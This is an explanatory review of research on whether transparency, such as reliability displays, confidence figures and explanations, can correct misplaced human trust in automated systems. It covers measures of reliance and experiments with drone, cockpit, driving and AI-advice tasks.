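# Whether transparency is enough to correct misplaced trust in automated systems, and the evidence for cognitive cues

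## What appropriate trust means and how it is measured

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. Researchers who study how people work with machines have written about it since the 1980s, because people keep using systems that perform badly and ignore ones that perform well. The older remedy is transparency, giving users information about how reliable the system is or how it reached its answer. A newer one is the trust calibration cue, a brief signal that appears when a user's behaviour suggests that their trust is misplaced. The question is whether transparency can correct misplaced trust without such cues.

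In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), people in a simulator operated a drone that inspects roads for potholes. They could inspect each stretch of road by eye or leave it to the drone's automatic inspection. Suppose the automatic inspection works well all morning but starts to miss potholes when a storm arrives, and the operator keeps using it. A reliability figure on the screen might be enough to make her switch to inspecting by eye, or she might not read it until something interrupts her.

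### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most later researchers take their definitions from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, handing over the task or using the system's output. Lee and See connect the two with a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Often something interrupts this sequence, such as a heavy workload, a shortage of time or a user's confidence in their own skill. The drone operator might have lost all trust in automatic inspection and still rely on it heavily because checking the road by eye would take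 another hour.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities. Over-trust is more trust than those capabilities warrant, and under-trust is less. (Lee and See call under-trust "distrust", a word other researchers use in a different sense.) Both are errors of attitude. Lee and See take their terms for the corresponding errors of behaviour from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, in which misuse is over-reliance on automation and disuse is neglect or underuse of it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused automation when they let a malfunctioning navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers, and so lost much of the benefit, are an example of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which are frequent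 when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

Trust can be right on average but wrong in every individual case. Suppose that a drone's automatic inspection finds 95% of potholes in dry weather and 55% in rain, that it rains half the time, and that the operator always expects 75%. Her expectation matches the drone's average, but she under-trusts it in dry weather and over-trusts it in rain. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability. They also describe functional specificity, the degree to which a person trusts each function of a system separately (the drone may navigate very well and still miss potholes), and resolution, which is low when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

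### Four kinds of transparency

Researchers use "transparency" to refer to at least four kinds of information, and evidence about one kind may not apply to the others.

A reliability display gives the system's success rate over many cases, such as the 95% and 55% above. A confidence figure applies to a single output, such as a 62% chance that a particular patch of road contains a pothole. An explanation describes the reasoning behind an output or how the system works in general. For example, the software might outline the dark patch that led it to mark a pothole. A statement of limits describes the conditions in which the system is known to fail, such as standing water on the road. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, advises developers to provide accuracy rates, confidence scores and known failure conditions alongside explanations of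 individual outputs.

If the reliability display averages over the whole season, the operator has to work out for herself that the average no longer applies after the storm. A confidence figure is useful only if it falls when accuracy falls. An explanation lets her catch an error if she can check the outlined patch in the image, but it doesn't help with a pothole that the software missed. A statement of limits helps only if she notices that the road is wet and remembers what she read.

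The four kinds of information also give people different grounds for trust. Lee and See distinguish performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended). Reliability displays and confidence figures concern performance, explanations concern process, and statements of limits come closest to purpose. Lee and See thought that interfaces and training that convey all three could make trust more appropriate. But more than twenty years ago they also made the theoretical claim that transparency alone is not enough, writing that the mere availability of information "will not ensure appropriate trust".

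### Preventing misplaced trust and correcting it

A designer can try to prevent misplaced trust or correct it once a user has it. Telling the drone operator during training that automatic inspection fails on wet roads is prevention. Getting her to stop using it when a storm comes after forty good inspections is correction, and by then she has a history with the system and probably a habit of relying on it.

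Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, describe a proposal from research on human–robot teams for "trust dampening", meant for people who expect too much of a machine. It includes showing them examples of failures, the system's performance history or a description of its limitations. Any of these could be shown before first use or long after it. Peters and Visser also point out that making people more willing to rely on a system reduces disuse, but making them less willing does not properly correct over-trust, because over-trusting users lack the ability to find reasons against relying on the system in the particular cases where it is wrong.

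If participants see a reliability display from the first trial and then rely on the system sensibly, the display may have prevented misplaced trust, but the experiment doesn't show whether the display could correct misplaced trust that already exists. To test correction, researchers have to let people come to trust the system, change its reliability, wait until people rely on it too much or too little, and only then intervene. The field has moved roughly in that direction. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) describes early studies as supplying uncertainty, confidence or reliability information consistently, and more recent systems as choosing when to supply it or adapting their behaviour to the user.

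### Asking people about their trust

Because trust is an attitude, researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. The most common one in AI research is the Trust between People and Automation scale, in which people rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Jian, Bisantz and Drury designed it to treat trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested that assumption with 1,485 people in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024). Each participant watched one video of an automated car and one of a chatbot, and saw one system perform well and the other fail. A single dimension fitted the ratings poorly. A model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, although one of its fit statistics still missed the usual threshold. A fall in the combined score could therefore mean less trust, more distrust or both.

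General attitudes to automation are a weak guide to misuse. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured how many automation failures people detected while the automation's reliability stayed constant. People with high scores on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of failures and people with low scores detected 18.7%, although the scale's name suggests that high scorers would detect fewer.

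Calibration is a relation between trust and capability, so a study that measures only trust cannot establish it. In May and June 2026, Rehman surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom picked one AI system they had used and answered every question about it. Self-assessed calibration was strongly associated with both trust (standardised coefficient 0.63) and self-reported reliance (0.60). The indirect link from finding a system explainable to relying on it was slight (0.05). The two large coefficients do not show that trust was well calibrated, because Rehman had no data on how well the systems performed and did not record which kinds people chose. If one respondent's system is right 95% of the time and another's 60% of the time, and both strongly agree that their trust matches their system's performance, they get the same score, though at least one of them may be badly mistaken. Rehman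 acknowledges that the study measures perceived calibration, and that people who trust a system may simply feel sure of their trust, even when it is excessive.

### Observing what people do

The simplest behavioural measure is the choice between manual and automatic operation. To judge whether that choice is appropriate, a researcher needs to know how well the system performs and how well the person would do alone, since even a mediocre system is the right choice for someone who would do worse without it. The choice also depends on people's confidence in themselves. Peters and Visser cite work by Lee and Moray in which operators left automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

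When a system advises a person who makes the decision, experimenters often have participants answer first, then see the advice and choose whether to revise. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant moves to the system's answer. It doesn't account for whether the advice was correct, but two other rates do. The over-reliance rate is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its correct recommendations that they reject.

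Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. In the pothole task, the ingredients are the hit rate (the share of real potholes that the operator reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound stretches that she reports as potholes). The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Somebody who reports potholes everywhere has many hits and just as high a false-alarm rate, and the difference comes to nothing. The same formula works for advice if accepting a correct recommendation counts as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. It then measures how well the user tells good advice from bad, separately from how inclined they are to accept advice at all. (The separation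 is clean only if the underlying impressions really do follow bell curves of equal width.)

### A worked example

Suppose a user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an adviser that gives 80 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer. All figures in this example are invented.

| User | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Right decisions (of 100) | d′ |
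|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any intervention | 72 | 14 | 70% | 10% | 78 | 0.76 |
| After a warning that makes her suspicious of everything | 24 | 2 | 10% | 70% | 42 | 0.76 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 20 | none |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 | none |
| After help in spotting the adviser's errors | 72 | 4 | 20% | 10% | 88 | 2.12 |

The warning lowers the user's reliance without making it more appropriate. Her over-reliance rate drops from 70% to 10%, but she now rejects 56 of the 80 correct recommendations and gets barely half as many decisions right as before. She is also no better at telling good advice from bad, since d′ has not changed. If she became so suspicious that she rejected every recommendation, her over-reliance would be zero, the best possible score, but she would be right only 20 times in 100. The formula for d′ has no finite value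 at 0% or 100%, but someone who treats correct and wrong advice identically is not discriminating between them.

Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of appropriate trust. The user who accepts all the advice makes 80 right decisions, two more than the user who is slightly able to tell good advice from bad. Only the user who learns to spot errors does better than the adviser would alone.

### How studies differ

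Researchers do not all report the same measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 peer-reviewed studies, selected from 729 search results, that objectively measure appropriate reliance on AI advice. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report over-reliance, and only eight report under-reliance. By its tabulation, five of the studies that report over-reliance give no under-reliance rate, though one of the five has a related measure. In the other four, a reader cannot easily rule out that participants simply became more suspicious.

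Studies also use the same terms to mean different things. Ten of the 22 studies take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which accepting any wrong recommendation is over-reliance. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who look only at cases where one of the person's first answer and the advice is correct and the other is wrong. They measure relative AI reliance (how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice) and relative self-reliance (how often people who were right keep their answer despite wrong advice). The other two follow Cabitza and colleagues, who focus on how far a technology dominates its users. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" in Cabitza's.

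The choice of measure can change the result severalfold, even for the same person making the same 100 decisions. Suppose that the user in the earlier example, before any intervention, had first answered alone. Her answers matched 60 of the adviser's correct recommendations and 10 of its wrong ones, which leaves 30 disagreements. She accepted 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations, so her over-reliance is 70% by the traditional measure. But 10 of those 14 matched her own answer, so she gave up a right answer only four times. Raees and Papangelis also give a narrower formula, which divides the number of right answers a person gave up by all initial disagreements. By that formula, her over-reliance is 4 out of 30, or 13%. Her switch rate is 53%, and her relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both 60%.

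The reviewed experiments also differ from the drone operator's situation. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies simulated the AI. Most treat reliance as fixed in each interaction, and Raees and Papangelis found little work on how it changes as a system's performance changes. The operator has to cope with such a change in performance once the storm has passed.

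## Theories of why information does or does not change trust

### The case for transparency

When a drone operator lets software inspect a stretch of road, she can see how well it works, and what she sees affects whether she uses it on the next stretch. Lee and See describe this as a closed loop in which trust leads people to rely on automation, relying on it lets them observe its results, and the results raise or lower their trust. If people observed those results accurately, the loop would correct misplaced trust on its own.

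But the loop works slowly. In the studies that Lee and See review, trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually after it was gone. Lee and Moray modelled this inertia with a time-series equation that accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance. The loop can also lead similar people to very different levels of trust. An operator who trusts the drone just enough to try it may see it do well and come to trust it much more, while a colleague who trusts it slightly less works by eye and doesn't learn how well it performs.

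Transparency saves operators time because, for example, a reliability display summarizes hundreds of inspections that they would otherwise have to sit through. Lee and See advise designers to show how the automation has performed, how its performance depends on the situation, and the intermediate results of its algorithms in a form that operators can understand. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better because people can understand it. They had some evidence that such information helps. Pilots who knew that a tool for predicting aircraft movements was not completely reliable divided their attention more appropriately between the predictions and the raw data. In a signal detection task, participants gave more weight to reliable sources when brightness on the screen indicated how reliable each source was.

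Jessie Chen and colleagues' model of situation awareness-based agent transparency sets out which information an operator needs. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them, which psychologists commonly divide into perceiving what is there, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next. The model has a level of information for each. For the drone, level 1 would be its current task (inspecting stretch 41 automatically), level 2 the reasoning (the software marked a dark patch as a pothole, and rain is blurring the camera), and level 3 a forecast with its uncertainty (about half of the remaining results will probably be wrong). *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020), the doctoral thesis that is the source of the drone experiments, quotes a matching definition of transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand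 a system's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. A season's average success rate would give the operator very little of this information. Chen's model describes what the operator should be able to know but doesn't predict whether she will act on it.

### How fast experience corrects trust

A small calculation shows how much a display could add to experience. Suppose the operator's trust is simply her estimate of how often automatic inspection gets a stretch right, and that she revises it by Bayes' rule, the mathematics of updating a belief on new evidence. A convenient way to write such a belief is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), in which a and b act like counts of right and wrong results. Its mean is

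a / (a + b)

and each new result adds one to a or to b, provided that she learns whether it was right. Call that a scored result. She starts at Beta(9, 1), with a mean of 0.90, which matches the drone's reliability in dry weather. Then the storm comes and the reliability falls to 0.50. Okamura's first drone experiment used the same drop, from 90% to 50%; the other figures here are imaginary.

| What happens after the storm | Her belief | Mean |
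|---|---|---|
| She gets no scored results | Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 |
| She gets six scored results, three right and three wrong | Beta(12, 4) | 0.75 |
| She gets the same six after a longer history, Beta(90, 10) | Beta(93, 13) | 0.88 |
| She sees a display of 50% and gives it the weight of ten scored results | Beta(14, 6) | 0.70 |
| She takes a display of 50% at face value | – | 0.50 |

After six scored results, half of them wrong, she still expects the drone to be right three times in four. Her estimate stays high because of her earlier record of the drone's results, and a longer record would keep it higher. If she fully believes a display of the drone's actual accuracy, her estimate matches that accuracy at once.

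But if she gets 80% of stretches right by eye, she should switch to her own judgment as soon as her estimate of the system's accuracy drops below 0.80, rather than waiting for it to reach 0.50. Two right and two wrong results are enough to lower it to 0.79 (11/14). With the longer history, she would need 34 results, half of them wrong.

This use of Bayes' rule also favours the display, because it treats the drone's reliability as fixed and so counts the dry morning as evidence about the wet afternoon. An operator who suspected that the storm had changed something would discount the morning. If she ignored it entirely and went back to Beta(1, 1), which treats every possible reliability as equally likely, the same six results would take her to Beta(4, 4), with a mean of 0.50. A trust calibration cue could prompt her to do that without containing any figures. A false alarm would make her underestimate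 the drone, since she would start from 0.50 when it was still right nine times in ten.

Human memory discounts old evidence to some extent anyway. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, model calibration as ordinary learning from stored experiences. Each experience consists of the cues in the situation, the choice the person made and the outcome. Apart from random noise, a memory's strength is

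log Σ t⁻ᵈ

where the sum runs over every occasion on which the person used that memory, t is the time since then and d sets how fast it fades. Frequent and recent experiences therefore count most. Facing a new stretch of road, the operator expects a blend of the outcomes she remembers, and the memories that are strongest and most like the present situation dominate the blend. A wet road brings back other wet roads, if she has any to remember. After a series of decisions, the model's general estimate of the automation was comparable to the ratings that people gave. In this model a display reading is one more cue in the situation, and much of its influence comes from the outcomes that the user has seen alongside it. Somebody who has never seen "50%" on the screen before may not take it at face value.

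### From seeing a display to acting on it

A user who sees a number on the screen has to go through several steps before changing their behaviour, and can stop at any of them. De Visser and colleagues, cited by Okamura, divide the processing of information about trustworthiness into perception, comprehension, projection, decision and execution. Chen's model covers only the first three.

The drone operator has to notice that the figure has dropped from 90% to 50% and understand that it refers to the road in front of her, not to the whole season. Then she has to foresee that the drone will get about half of the remaining stretches wrong, decide that inspecting by eye is better, and do it. If 80% of operators got through each step, and the steps were independent, only 33% would change their behaviour.

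Information about a system's reliability may fail to change trust for several reasons. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, a review, reports that users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability, so an operator might not notice a drop from 90% to 85%. Liao and Sundar (2022) point out in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* that existing trust affects which information people select and how they interpret it, which suggests that the people who most need a display may be the least inclined to look at it. Lebiere and colleagues note that people may misinterpret an unfamiliar reading or not know what to do with it, and that they may ignore a display if the automation seems to do better than the display indicates. Lee and See cite research in which people judged risks differently when they got counts and vivid examples instead of percentages,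 so "wrong on 5 of the last 10 stretches" might affect the operator's trust more than "50%".

*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies in which people who reported high trust sometimes chose to work manually, and people who reported low trust sometimes relied on poor automation, particularly when their workload was high. Correcting someone's trust therefore may not correct their reliance. Drnec and colleagues treat relying on automation as a decision in which a person weighs the risks and rewards of each option. They argue that something salient has to trigger this decision, such as an alert, a sudden change in the surroundings or a feeling that something is wrong. A figure that is always on the screen may never trigger it.

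A cue could prompt the operator to reconsider when she would otherwise carry on, which is roughly what Okamura and Yamada wanted from cues that prompt users to restart calibration. Okamura also wanted the cue to reach the user through a different channel from the reliability display, because a user whose trust is badly off is probably already having trouble understanding the display. But a cue can't explain the display, so an operator who thinks "50%" is the battery level will not learn otherwise from a warning sign. And an operator who has no time to inspect the road by eye can agree with the cue and still leave the inspection to the drone.

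Cues can also come too late. Drnec and colleagues observe that inappropriate reliance on automation can't be prevented once it has happened, so they hope to predict the decision to rely on it from physiological signals. A cue triggered by behaviour that reveals misplaced trust appears only after the user has made at least one bad choice. This delay could matter a great deal in a car, though it matters little over a long series of road inspections.

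### When the user gets no new evidence

Okamura argues that misplaced trust can sustain itself. People recalibrate their trust only when they get new evidence, they get new evidence only when they change their behaviour, and they have no reason to change their behaviour while their trust stays the same. He takes this point from Adams and colleagues and concludes that users need a new trigger to break the cycle.

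This is persuasive for someone who works manually. Suppose the operator stopped using automatic inspection during the storm, and the software recovers when the weather clears. She is inspecting by eye, so she never sees it succeed, and without scored results her estimate stays as low as it was in the storm. Lee and See think this may be one reason trust doesn't fully recover when automation improves. They add that it depends on the kind of automation. An operator running a pump by hand can't watch the automatic controller work, but a system that highlights possible targets on a screen remains visible to someone who ignores its advice.

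A person who delegates can watch the automation run but may not know the right answers. If the drone reports a clear stretch and she sees nothing else, a missed pothole looks the same to her as sound road. She might even count the lack of any visible error as a success. If she takes all six results after the storm to be right, her belief becomes Beta(15, 1) and her trust rises to 0.94, even though the drone gets half of them wrong. Lee and See describe a similar spiral, in which people monitor highly trusted automation less often and so may trust it more and more despite occasional faults.

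If users can see the errors, however, they have the evidence. In Okamura's simulator, people who delegated to the drone saw its verdict and the road image together for three seconds, so they could have checked at least some of the verdicts themselves. If such a user keeps over-trusting the drone, the more likely causes are inattention or a belief that is slow to change.

The argument has a bigger weakness as a case against transparency, which is that it concerns only the evidence people get by using a system. A reliability display gives them evidence whether or not they use it. The operator who works by eye can watch the displayed reliability climb back to 90% without delegating any stretch, and Okamura's participants had such a display on screen throughout. Missing evidence explains why experience may not be enough to correct trust. If anything, that is a reason to add a display, and a reason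 to add a cue only if users ignore the display or don't believe it.

A cue could still give people a reason to try something different. An operator who works manually might delegate a few stretches and get the evidence she lacked. It is less clear that a cue would help an operator who already delegates. If it makes her inspect by eye instead, she learns about the road but not about the drone, and she may be left trusting the drone too little, instead of too much, when the weather clears. She would learn more by inspecting a few stretches herself and comparing her answers with the drone's.

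Even so, a period of manual work can help people detect automation failures. Lee and See report a flight simulation in which the automation returned the monitoring of engine status to participants for ten minutes. Afterwards, participants detected automation failures substantially better than when the monitoring stayed automatic throughout.

People sometimes look for new evidence without a cue. *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* (2021) describes a game in which 44 participants repeatedly divided 40 points between themselves and three counterparts. All the counterparts were computer programs with fixed strategies, though the researchers told half of the participants that they were playing with other people. For the first 70 rounds, a counterpart that accepted points returned three times as many. After that, it returned, on average, only as many as it had received. Participants then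 trusted their previously trusted counterparts less and tried to build trust with the ones they had distrusted. The paper treats this as useful over-trust, since people may have to trust a counterpart more than the evidence warrants to find out whether it deserves that trust. It also questions whether someone with only old evidence should keep trust at its old level, as the Bayesian operator does. But these participants saw what an investment had earned as soon as it went through, while a person who relies on pothole software often can't see the result right away.

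### Whether checking is worth the effort

An operator who notices the display, understands it and could find the right answers may still decide not to look for them. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose experiments concern explanations, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against what they stand to gain from checking. Lee and See cite a related suggestion by Neville Moray that operators who seem to monitor automation too little may be following an optimal pattern that balances the effort of monitoring against the probability of failure.

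In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

(1 − r) × q × L > c

where r is how reliable the user believes the system to be, q is the chance that a check exposes an error, L is the loss from leaving the error alone and c is the cost of the check. Say that an uncorrected error costs the operator ten minutes later on, and that a check takes one minute and exposes 80% of errors. If she believes the drone is right 90% of the time, a check saves her 0.8 minutes on average and isn't worth it. At 0.75, where the six scored results left her, it saves 2 minutes, and at 0.50 it saves 4. So over-trust can make checking look like a waste of time when checking is what would correct the over-trust. A reliability display can break into this because it changes r directly. But if a check took five minutes, she would be right to skip it even at 0.50, and neither a display nor a cue should change her mind.

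Reading the display is part of the effort. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that continually monitoring such information can increase people's workload, and *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* makes the general point that trust saves effort while calibrating it takes effort. In theory, the cue's clearest advantage is that the operator doesn't have to keep looking at the figure if the cue reliably interrupts her when it matters. She loses that advantage if the cue misses cases, because she then has to watch the display anyway, or if it goes off so often that responding to it becomes a chore.

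It also follows that some apparent over-reliance is a sensible choice. In the task that Lebiere and colleagues modelled, an automated assistant pointed to a target instantly and was right 70% of the time, while a human commander's pointer was always right but took five seconds to arrive. Choosing the automation isn't necessarily over-trust if five seconds matter. In an extension of his framework that he has not tested, Okamura gives the example of a driver who hands over to the car because she wants to text. A cue telling her that she drives better than the car might be correct, but it would not address her reason for handing over.

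A check that can't expose an error (q = 0) is never worth making, however quick it is and whatever the stakes. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. An outline around a supposed pothole lets people do this, but a list of the image features that the software weighed most heavily may not, even if the list is accurate. An explanation could therefore be true, clear and quick to read without reducing over-reliance.

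Transparency could also make over-reliance worse. Liao and Sundar describe how people who lack the ability or motivation to study information closely rely on mental shortcuts. They cite a survey of 2,500 people, who mentioned visual design more often than any other feature when judging whether to trust a website. An explanation that the operator can't check might increase trust in the same way as an attractive design.

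However, users can accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones without verifying any if the system shows a confidence figure that falls when its accuracy falls.

A cue can't make an answer verifiable either. It can prompt the operator to recheck the road image, which helps if the pothole is visible there. If it isn't, she can only become more suspicious of every result during the storm, including the correct ones. Her reliance could still become more appropriate over the whole day, as long as the cue appears only when the drone is performing badly and she trusts the drone again when the road dries.

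## Experiments on continuous displays of reliability and confidence

In some experiments, people notice a reliability display, understand it and act on it, though in theory they could fail at any of these steps. The best evidence comes from flight and driving simulators, where a bad decision can end in a stall or a collision, so researchers can see whether a display changed what people did as well as how they rated the system.

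### Updated confidence in the cockpit

Ice can make an aircraft stall on its approach to land, and the pilot has little time to work out what is wrong. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports a test of two decision aids for this problem. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that showed the action to take. Accurate information from either aid helped. When the information was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display.

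McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a way to show pilots when an automated aid is likely to be wrong. The aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle icing, and 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw a continuously updated display of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

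The pilots who saw updated confidence information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more closely.

Both groups had some transparency, so the experiment compares an overall average with a figure for the current case, not transparency with no transparency.

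The experiment is mainly evidence about preventing misplaced trust, since the pilots did not first spend a long time over-trusting the aid without the display. Okamura says that transparency research in general similarly aims to prevent over-trust and under-trust, not to deal with them once they occur. The reversals come closer to correction, because a pilot who follows bad advice, sees that the aircraft isn't responding and tries something else has corrected a mistake. But the mistake is recent and the aircraft's behaviour is evidence against it, so it is probably easier to undo than a habit of relying on a drone after forty good inspections.

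### Drivers who can see the car's limits

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen distance behind the one ahead, but it can brake only so hard, and its sensors can fail. Lee, who wrote *Trust in Automation* with See, went on to study how to show drivers these limits. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee describe a graphical display whose overall shape changes with the state of the cruise control. It combines three quantities:

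- time headway, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed
- time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing
- range rate, which is how fast the gap is changing

An invented case shows why these quantities are useful. Say that a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 40 metres behind a lorry travelling at 15. The time headway is 1.3 seconds and the time to collision is 2.7 seconds. If the lorry holds its speed, avoiding it requires a deceleration of at least

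(closing speed)² / (2 × gap) = 15² / (2 × 40) = 2.8 metres per second squared

If the cruise control cannot brake hard enough, the driver has to step in. She is unlikely to calculate this while driving, but a display that shows the gap closing can let her see the problem before the system reaches its limit.

Seppelt and Lee studied two failures. In traffic, the situation demanded more braking than the system could apply, and in rain, the sensors failed. A display can let the driver watch the car approach its braking limit. But a sensor may fail suddenly, and a display that depends on that sensor can show at most that the signal is gone, not what the sensor has missed.

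Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, conclude that continuous feedback on how a system is performing relative to its limits can get people to respond proactively, provided that designers consider how much looking and thinking the display demands. This again supports prevention, because a driver who has been following the state of the car acts early, and no system has to detect that she trusts it too much.

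Helldin and colleagues (2013) displayed a self-driving car's uncertainty more directly, using seven bars in the instrument cluster that showed how well the car could drive itself at that moment. Drivers who had the bars took over the driving faster than drivers who didn't, and could also spend longer on other tasks.

If the bars had only made drivers distrust the car, they would probably have taken over faster but spent less time on other things. Drivers who can take over quickly and still do other things seem to be watching the car when it needs watching and leaving it alone when it doesn't, which is what appropriate reliance requires. As in the cockpit, they had the display before they could come to trust the car too much. They could also look at the road to check whether the car was performing well.

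Other uncertainty displays tested in driving simulators have produced similar benefits. When the automation failed, drivers who had a simple uncertainty symbol had more time left before a collision than drivers without one. They also rated their trust in the automation higher, which on its own might have suggested over-trust, although they knew more about the system's fallibility and behaved more safely. A different visual display made takeovers safer but significantly increased drivers' workload and interfered with their other tasks.

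### Confidence figures for single recommendations

A driver or pilot usually finds out quickly when the machine makes a mistake, but someone who can't check a system's advice may have little to go on except its confidence figure. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), studied a similar situation with 41 students who searched simulated radar images for a hidden target.

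The students saw each image for one second. An automated aid then showed its confidence that the image had contained a target, as a coloured bar with a figure of 75%, 50% or 25%, and the student decided whether it had. On some trials the aid gave no advice. The figures were accurate, in that 75% of the images given a figure of 75% contained a target, and likewise for 50% and 25%. After every decision the students learned whether they had been right.

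The students' answers followed the display closely. The table covers the clearer of two sets of images. Spain and Bliss give averages for the number of targets students reported and for the false-alarm rates, and the share of correct decisions can be calculated from these.

| Displayed confidence | Images on which students reported a target | False-alarm rate | Right decisions | Right decisions from always giving the likelier answer |
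|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% | 62% | 50% |
| 25% | 34% | 26% | 70% | 75% |

Spain and Bliss conclude that participants calibrated their compliance to the system's confidence. The students did trust the displayed figure and respond to it, but they did not make the best use of it. When the display showed 75% confidence, they reported a target on 77% of the images and were right on 70%, even though they had both the image and the display. A student who ignored the image and reported a target every time the display showed 75% would have been right on 75% of those trials. Reporting targets at the same rate as they occur, which psychologists call probability matching, is a poor strategy for anyone who can't see which images contain them.

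Spain and Bliss also treat the extra false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence, and compare them to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically. This seems too harsh, because when targets are common and hard to see, someone who wants to be right as often as possible should report targets more often, even though this raises more false alarms on images without one. Whether the extra false alarms are a drawback depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed target.

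An accurate confidence figure may not be enough, because a system's reputation can change how much weight people give it. Half of the students read that their aid was a highly advanced system called SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR, and the other half that it was an obsolete one called CONTRAST DETECTOR. This made no significant difference with the clearer images. With poorer images and a displayed confidence of 75%, students reported a target on 20.3 of 24 images if they had the "expert" aid and on 17.8 if they had the "novice". With a displayed confidence of 50%, the counts were 15.7 and 12.8. The displayed figures were equally accurate in both groups, but students gave them more weight when the aid had a better reputation and the images gave them less information of their own.

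By 2020, researchers were testing displays of confidence scores for machine-learning predictions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that participants were more likely to trust a prediction when the model's score was above 80%, and more sceptical when it was below 60%. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that study and adds that the scores helped participants identify cases in which following the model was risky.

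This is evidence that people's reliance can follow a model's confidence from one case to the next, but it doesn't show that their decisions get better. A person who rejects a doubtful prediction has to come up with her own answer, which may be no more accurate if she and the model find the same cases hard. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Not All Trust is the Same* that people and AI systems do best together when each knows something the other doesn't. They describe earlier results on confidence and explanations as contradictory. Some studies found better calibration, while in others the additional information increased over-reliance or had no effect on trust.

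### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

One reason for such mixed results could be that the confidence scores are sometimes wrong. Fregosi and colleagues tested this with 184 people, who solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone. They then saw a simulated AI system's advice, with a phrase describing its confidence as high, moderate or slight, and could change their answer. The advice was right on half of the puzzles, while people in an earlier pilot study had been right only about 26% of the time.

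Fregosi and colleagues call the system's confidence calibrated when it was high for correct advice or low for wrong advice, as it was on eight puzzles. On seven puzzles the confidence was miscalibrated, meaning it was high for wrong advice or low for correct advice. On the remaining five it was moderate.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers with calibrated confidence (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), but by two points with miscalibrated confidence, where the interval included zero.

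The measures of bias show where the difference came from. One compares how often people who were right at first gave up their answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it, and a value above 1 means they gave it up more often. The value was 0.14 when the wrong advice came with low confidence and 0.46 when it came with high confidence, so people kept the right answer more often than not in both cases. A second measure covers people who were wrong at first and received correct advice. A value above 1 means they failed to reach the right answer more often than they reached it. The value was about 0.5 with high confidence and about 6 with low confidence. In this experiment, showing low confidence in correct advice seems to have done at least as much damage as showing high confidence in wrong advice.

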